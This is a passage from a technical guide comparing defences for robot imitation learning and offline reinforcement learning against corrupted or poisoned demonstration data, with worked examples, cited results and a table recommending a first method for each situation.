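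Density-ratio weights should behave more like the first of these defences, because the extra error in their bounds is proportional to the corrupted share of the reference set. But even a small share can be enough to plant a trigger.

Careful inspection may not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting changed labels but close to chance when an attacker had altered only the images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that inspectors missed over 86% of those samples. Watching the video of a robot demonstration would not reveal that the recorder had stored the wrong actions, but replaying those actions in a simulator would.

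### Clean behaviour that the reference set lacks

Han and colleagues point out that a defence with only clean examples must treat every departure from them as suspect. A skilled operator with an unfamiliar style can therefore receive the same low weight as an attacker. Li and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a memorising discriminator gives no weight to good samples missing from the reference set.

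Under-representation causes a milder form of the problem. A recovery manoeuvre, such as steering back after drifting towards the kerb, might occur in 5% of clean runs but only 0.5% of supervised reference runs, which tend to go more smoothly. If α is 0.4 and corrupted runs never contain the manoeuvre, it occurs in 0.6 × 5% = 3% of the untrusted runs. Its estimated weight is then 0.5/3 = 0.167, a tenth of the correct 5/3 = 1.67.

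If no other data covered the same states, this would not change the best action there, because every sample would have the same low weight. The harm comes when corrupted runs reach those states too. Take 1,000 untrusted runs, of which 30 contain the recovery and 100 drift in the same way but then steer wrongly. Suppose the discriminator gives the 100 bad runs an average weight of 0.02, or 2 in total. Counting one steering choice per run, the policy learns the following:

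| Recovery's share of the reference set | Weight of each recovery | Total weight of recoveries | Probability of steering wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.67 | 50 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.167 | 5 | 29% |
| None, with all 130 runs at the floor | 0.001 | 0.03 | 77% |

The last row is no better than plain BC. Recoveries matter most in these states, because the policy reaches them only after a mistake and another mistake may end the run. Early stopping helps keep corrupted actions out of the policy, but it can make the loss of recoveries worse because a network takes longer to learn samples with low weights.

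Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured a similar loss in image classifiers. They tested a defence that removes training images whose effect on the model is unlike that of other images. It removed legitimate images from the smallest group at about the same rate as poisoned ones. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the smallest group was blond men, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40.5% to 54.8% when the researchers stopped the defence from removing under-represented images. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases.

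Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences that use a small clean reference set to have the same problem, but they did not test any. They suggest that a reference set balanced across groups might avoid it.

Filtering robot demonstrations by some quality scores also discards useful behaviour. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested a published score that measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself. Averaged over ten seeds, BC policies trained on the best-scoring runs succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for policies trained on a random selection of the same size. Successful runs needed large movements near the object, while failed runs often hovered and so scored well. In a synthetic example, a run with a deliberate correction also scored worse than the same run without it.

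*CUPID* (2025) likewise reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes do worse than random selection. These measures are not density ratios, but a discriminator trained on unusually smooth reference runs could develop the same bias against corrections.

The composition of the reference set may matter more than its size. In Han and colleagues' image experiments, the spread of verified clean examples across classes had more effect than their number. This favours picking reference runs from each situation over drawing them at random.

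Corrupted runs found during checking are also worth keeping, because they could help an engineer tell corruption from behaviour that is merely unfamiliar. Nobody has shown this for density-ratio weighted BC, but Han and colleagues tested a similar idea on images. They compared training images with a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. Against three kinds of attack, this method caught at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

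### Tests to run before relying on the weights

The engineer can start by inspecting the 20 runs with the lowest weights and the 20 with the highest. Good runs with low weights often have something in common, such as an operator or a task that the reference set lacks. Bad runs with high weights may point to a corrupted reference run that resembles them. Since inspection misses subtle changes, finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

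Averaging the weights by task, operator and recording date can reveal problems that a single histogram does not show. If corruption is spread evenly and the reference set has the right proportions, the average weight in each group should be about 1. A group with an average of 0.1 is either mostly corrupted or under-represented in the reference set, and checking ten of its runs by hand should usually show which.

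Injecting known corruption is a stronger test. Scoring altered copies of clean runs tests only the discriminator. To test the whole defence, the engineer can add altered runs to the untrusted data, repeat every stage of training and measure how the policy performs. Several kinds of change are needed:

| Added to the untrusted data | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Runs with random noise on every action | Weights hardly fall |
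| Runs with a small constant offset | The policy's actions shift in the same direction |
| Runs with one wrong action at a key moment | The policy repeats the error |
| Runs with a harmless cue tied to one action | The policy responds to the cue |
| Clean recoveries and rare tasks | Weights fall far below those of other clean runs |

Measuring the policy matters because good detection does not guarantee good performance. In Bedi's early-release test, two scores had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.76, but the policies trained on their selections succeeded 48% and 37% of the time, compared with 36% without filtering.

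Injected failures should also last as long as clean runs. A second study by Bedi (2026), *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, used 80 demonstrations, and in 64 of them the object was released early. Failed runs lasted 500 steps and successful ones about 325, so run length alone separated them perfectly. After Bedi cut every run to 324 steps, the AUC of a nearest-neighbour score based on clean reference runs fell from 1.00 to 0.71.

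The success rates in that study should be treated with more caution. Each filter kept 60 of the 80 runs, and at least 44 of those 60 were defective. Two filters still produced policies that succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 3% for a policy trained on all 80 runs. It is hard to see how removing at most 20 bad runs could make so much difference.

The evaluation should then compare the weighted policy with reference-only BC, plain BC and BC trained on a random subset. Bassi's comparison, which used subsets of equal size and ten seeds per condition, is a good model for the random-subset test. If reference-only BC does as well as the weighted policy, the untrusted data adds risk without measured benefit.

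Rare situations need their own tests because ordinary runs include too few of them. If 5% of ordinary runs need a recovery, 50 test runs will include only two or three. Failing all of them would lower the overall success rate by about 5 percentage points, which is close to the 4-point standard error for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time. Starting 50 runs from states that require the recovery would measure its success rate with a standard error of at most 7 points. The engineer should report that rate separately, next to the rate for reference-only BC from the same starting states.

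## When another defence fits better

Density-ratio weighting is useful when the reference set is representative enough to train a discriminator but too small for reference-only BC to do well. An engineer may have no such set, or enough trusted data to ignore the rest. Other defences rely on agreement among the demonstrations, each one's effect on the trained policy, test runs or rewards.

The choice also depends on whether the recorded actions are the ones the demonstrator actually took. Methods that judge an action by its outcome, such as ILID, can catch a poor demonstrator's mistakes but not actions that a faulty recorder logged incorrectly.

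### Taking a median instead of an average

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that needs no reference set. The method, Robust Behavior Cloning, splits the state-action pairs at random into small batches, computes the average loss in each batch and uses the median of those averages. A corrupted pair affects only its own batch's average, so the median stays close to the clean value as long as most batches are clean.

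Suppose a dataset holds nine steering commands for one state: eight of 1° and a corrupted one of −8°. In three batches of three, the average squared errors of two possible predictions are:

| Prediction | Clean batch | Clean batch | Corrupted batch | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0 | 0 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 22 | 8 | 1 |

The average favours 0°, the mean of all nine commands, while the median favours the correct 1°.

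The full method trains the policy against a rival policy. At each step it reshuffles the batches and finds the batch with the median difference between the two policies' losses. The policy then takes a gradient step to reduce that difference, and the rival takes one to increase it.

The theory limits the batch size to 1/(3α), where α is here the share of individual pairs that are corrupted. N pairs then form at least 3αN batches, so αN corrupted pairs can spoil at most a third of them. Batches can hold at most three pairs when α is 10%, and only one when α is 20%. When α is above one third, the limit is less than one pair, although Liu and colleagues define the problem for any α below one half.

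They prove that the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of order

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the allowed probability of failure and τ is the final value of the training objective. The first term matches the error of BC on clean data. But τ includes a part proportional to α, which more data does not remove. The guarantee is also an average over states, so it offers little protection against wrong actions concentrated at a critical moment, such as the gripper errors described earlier.

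Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on simulated Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant tasks, with 60,000 state-action pairs. They replaced up to 20% of the actions with random values or with the extremes, −1 and 1. Robust Behavior Cloning nearly matched the expert, while plain behavioural cloning (BC) did much worse. However, it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's return as BC took on clean data. They did not compare it with density-ratio weighting. The case for using Robust Behavior Cloning is therefore strongest when the dataset has no trusted part and the wrong actions are scattered, at rates up to about 20%.

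### Reweighting by an earlier policy

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, also use no reference set. They train a policy with plain BC, then train a new one, weighting each sample by the probability the earlier policy gives to the recorded action. Repeating this strengthens whatever behaviour is most common.

In the disjoint two-action example with α = 0.4, plain BC chooses the correct action, A, with odds of 1.5 to 1. Each further round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after five rounds in total they are 7.6 to 1 and the policy chooses A with probability 0.88. With α = 0.6, the same procedure lowers the probability of A from plain BC's 0.4 to 0.12. It also distorts clean data, almost eliminating B if clean demonstrators choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. The method therefore suits tasks with one right action in each state.

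Even when most of the data is clean, the method can learn an error that repeats exactly. If a fault records the same action in 20% of samples, those samples can form a higher peak in the action density than the expert's 80% when the expert's actions vary more. Sasaki and Yamashina got worse results when the wrong action was always zero than when it varied. A recorder that writes zeros when it loses its signal would produce this kind of error.

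The full method averages five policies, each trained on a separate part of the data, and runs for five rounds, so it takes 25 times as much training as BC. With 50,000 pairs on four simulated robots, it earned 75% of the expert's return on average, compared with 44% for five averaged BC policies and 20% for a single BC policy. Averaging alone accounts for almost half of the gain. The demonstrator in these tests carried out the wrong actions itself, so the labels matched what it did.

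Liu and colleagues compared Robust Behavior Cloning directly with Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, and Robust Behavior Cloning did better. They argue that, under reweighting, a wrong sample with a high weight in one round gains even more influence in the next. Reweighting may still be worth trying when α is between a third and a half, where the batch-size rule fails, because Sasaki and Yamashina tested it at error rates up to 50%.

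When more than half the data is corrupted, the engineer may not be able to tell from the recordings alone which part is clean, and then has to check some runs by hand. If 60% of the runs are corrupted (α = 0.6), checking 20 at random would yield about eight clean ones, enough to start a reference set.

### When the trusted runs are enough

Reference-only BC is unaffected by corruption in the untrusted data, so it is the best choice when the reference set is large enough. Sasaki and Yamashina suggest trying BC first when there are enough clean demonstrations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, BC on clean data reached expert level with very few state-action pairs, though the smallest dataset they tried had 5,000. But the amount needed varies by task, and a single reference run was far from enough in the noisy-expert test.

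An engineer can check whether more clean data would help by training on a quarter, half and all of the trusted reference runs. If performance has stopped improving, more clean runs of the same kind would add little, and so would a perfect filter. The engineer can also calculate how much data a perfect filter would add. With 200 trusted runs and 800 untrusted ones, of which 80% are corrupted (α = 0.8), it would add 160 clean runs, giving 1.8 times as much data. With 10 trusted runs and 1,000 untrusted ones at α = 0.4, it would add 600, giving 61 times as much.

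Reference-only BC is also the safest choice against hidden triggers, because the policy is never trained on the poisoned runs. It requires reference runs from a secure source, since inspection can miss a trigger.

### Weights learned from the resulting policy

With a small reference set, the engineer can choose weights by how well the resulting policy imitates the expert. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* does this with a method called ILMAR. ILMAR's discriminator estimates the probability that the recorded action is better than the current policy's action in the same state. The sample's weight is that probability if it exceeds one half, and zero otherwise.

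The discriminator learns from known rankings, in which expert actions rank above the policy's and both rank above random ones. The outer loop described earlier adds a second loss, the meta-goal, which is the policy's BC loss on the expert data after each update.

The paper compares ILMAR with ISW-BC and DWBC on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, a simulated human figure. All methods had one expert run as the reference set. The untrusted data held 400 expert runs plus 100, 400 or 1,600 runs from partly trained policies. The average scores were:

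| Method | 20% poorer runs | 50% poorer runs | 80% poorer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BC | 98 | 89 | 71 |
| DWBC | 66 | 67 | 76 |
| ISW-BC | 97 | 96 | 77 |
| ILMAR | 99 | 97 | 93 |

When 20% of the runs are poorer ones, pooled BC does as well as any weighting method. ILMAR's large advantage appears only at 80%, where the researchers tuned the balance between its two losses for each robot, while the baselines used their published settings. With five expert runs and no such tuning, ILMAR's lead over ISW-BC at 80% shrank from 16 points to 6.

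Adding the meta-goal to ISW-BC is a smaller change and gave much of the same benefit. At 80%, it raised ISW-BC's average from 77 to 88 with one expert run, and from 85 to 90 with five. The meta-goal did not work alone, because ILMAR scored only 59 without the ranking loss.

None of these tests included false labels. ILMAR should handle random ones well, because its discriminator learns to rank random actions last. A small, consistent error would be harder to handle, since the discriminator might still rank the corrupted action above the policy's own.

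### Selecting runs by their influence

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use them with a small trusted set to select robot demonstrations. They train a policy on all the data. For each training pair, they then compute the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action, which shows how learning from that pair would change the policy. A pair gets a high score if its gradient points the same way as that of some trusted pair. They average the scores over each demonstration and keep the demonstrations with the highest averages.

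Suppose a policy trained on mixed data predicts a steering value of 0.2 where the trusted action is 1 and the corrupted one is −1. Training on the trusted action would raise the prediction and training on the corrupted one would lower it, so their gradients point in opposite directions. But each pair is scored by how well its gradient matches the closest one among the trusted pairs. If trusted actions in similar states fall on both sides of the policy's prediction, a wrong action's gradient may also match one of theirs.

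With ten trusted runs, Lee and colleagues compared their method with two that select data by its similarity to the trusted set:

| Task | Training runs | Success with influence | Success with the better similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a can, simulated | 100 successful, 100 failed | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Grasping a banana, real robot | 60 successful, 40 failed | 86.7% | 56.7% |

The similarity methods measured distances between learned features and did not estimate density ratios. Lee and colleagues also gave each method the number of successful runs to keep, which an engineer would rarely know.

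Influence has a clear advantage in principle when the trusted and training runs show different scenes, because it can still identify useful movements. In a further test, the ten trusted runs showed a robot moving a banana, while the 80 training runs showed it moving other objects. A policy trained on the half with the best influence scores succeeded 93.3% of the time. A good discriminator could have rejected all 80 runs because none contained a banana.

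The method scores whole demonstrations, so it cannot keep the good part of one and drop the rest. Lee and colleagues tried selecting individual state-action pairs, but the selected data over-represented certain moments, such as grasping, and the policy did worse.

*CUPID* replaces the trusted set with test runs of the trained policy, each marked as a success or a failure. It favours demonstrations that made the actions in successful runs more likely and penalises those that did the same for failed runs. On a real robot, it used 25 test runs per task. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without dropping another on top of it, but the policy had learned to choose its movement partly from the background colour. Selecting demonstrations this way raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. In another task, the original policy failed every time, and selection raised the success rate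 to at least 84%.

The benefit depends on the data. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on another, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. Test runs also pose the safety problem described earlier for selection by online experience.

The compute required has been a barrier for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence calculation for a robot model with billions of parameters from 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours, mainly by compressing the gradients. On six real-robot tasks, training on two thirds of the demonstrations gave a 68% success rate, compared with 60% when training on all of them. With 150 trials per policy, this 8-point difference could be due to chance. The demonstrations were also high-quality, so the result provides little evidence about how the method handles corrupted ones.

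### Using rewards

If the recordings include reliable rewards, offline reinforcement learning can do better than the demonstrators. Yang and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) withstood corruption better than the other offline methods they tested. IQL is a form of weighted BC. It weights each action by e^(β × advantage), where β is a chosen constant and the advantage is an estimate of how much more return the action leads to than is usual in that state. With β = 1, an advantage of 2 gives a weight of 7.4 and an advantage of −2 gives 0.14.

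IQL coped well with random noise in states, actions and rewards, but not in next states. Corrupted next states sometimes produce extreme value estimates, which dominate a squared loss. Yang and colleagues' Robust IQL makes three changes:

- It normalises the states, so that features with large values do not dominate.
- It uses the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 costs 9.5 instead of the 50 it would cost under half the squared error.
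- It trains several value estimates and uses a chosen quantile of them, which is more stable than IQL's minimum of two.

A theorem for plain IQL bounds the loss from corruption by a term proportional to √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of samples. The term shrinks with more data only if ζ grows more slowly than N. When a fixed share of the data is corrupted, ζ grows in proportion to N, so collecting more of the same data does not reduce this term.

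Rewards also do little to expose wrongly recorded actions. Suppose the demonstrator chose action A but the recorder stored B. The reward and next state still result from A, so B looks as good as A. Checking rewards would therefore miss a consistent recording error.

Any comparison should include plain BC, since random corruption barely affected it in the same tests. Robust offline reinforcement learning is most useful when the demonstrators are mediocre and the policy can use the rewards to outperform them.

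Later work addresses cases that remain difficult. Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer drops random parts of the model's internal representations during training, uses Gaussian weights in the loss and repeatedly corrects the data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust methods fail when states, or several elements at once, are corrupted. Its remedy favours solutions whose loss changes little when the parameters change slightly, and it improved both IQL and Robust IQL.

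Rewards can also identify the good part of a mostly poor dataset. In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) use rewards to estimate a density ratio between good behaviour and the data. They discard samples with zero weight and repeat the process on the rest. Their method, Iterative Dual-RL, did better than plain BC and two other reward-based weighting methods on mixtures of expert and random runs. These tests used correct labels and rewards.

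The same paper also has a result that favours density ratios. When the researchers added an expert dataset to the standard D4RL data, discriminator-weighted BC beat established offline reinforcement learning methods on average. BC had information that the other methods lacked, and the data was uncorrupted. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who has both rewards and good reference runs should try weighting before reinforcement learning.

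### Repairing data instead of discarding it

If every run contains some noise, there may be no clean runs for a weighting method to favour. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, pick out the clean samples and then train diffusion models to restore the others. These models generate data by removing noise step by step. *ADG* (2025) applies a similar idea to offline reinforcement learning data with corrupted states, or with corrupted states, actions and rewards together. Repair keeps more data than filtering, but the model could "correct" a rare, valid action into a common one. Checking what it does to known recoveries would help catch this.

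### A first method to try

In the table, "compared" means researchers tested the method against relevant alternatives on similar data, and "argued" means the choice follows from how the methods work. The contamination levels are rough guides. "Small" means reference-only BC still improves with more trusted runs.

| Reference set | Likely contamination | Kind of corruption | Rewards | First method to try | Basis |
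|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Any | Any | Either | Reference-only BC | Argued |
| Small, from a secure source | Any | Hidden trigger | Either | Reference-only BC, then collect more trusted runs | Argued |
| Small | Up to 20% | Runs by weaker demonstrators | None | Pooled BC | Compared |
| Small | About 50% | Runs by weaker demonstrators | None | ISW-BC | Compared |
| Small | About 80% | Runs by weaker demonstrators | None | ILMAR, or ISW-BC with the meta-goal | Compared |
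| Small | About 30% | Random labels on whole runs | None | ISW-BC or DWBC | Compared |
| Small | 40–50% | Failed robot runs with true labels | None | Influence-based selection | Compared, but not with density ratios |
| None | Up to 20% of steps | Scattered wrong actions | None | Robust Behavior Cloning | Compared, but not with density ratios |
| None | A third to a half of steps | Varied wrong actions | None | Reweighting by an earlier policy | Argued |
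| None | Over half | Any | None | Check runs by hand to build a reference set | Argued |
| None, but test runs are safe | Unknown | Demonstrations of mixed quality | None | *CUPID* | Compared |
| None | Mostly poor runs | Poor behaviour with true labels | Reliable | Iterative Dual-RL | Compared |
| None | About 30% of steps | Noise in several elements, including next states | Partly corrupted | Robust IQL, with plain BC as a check | Compared |
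| Any | Nearly every run | Mild noise throughout | Either | Data restoration | Argued |
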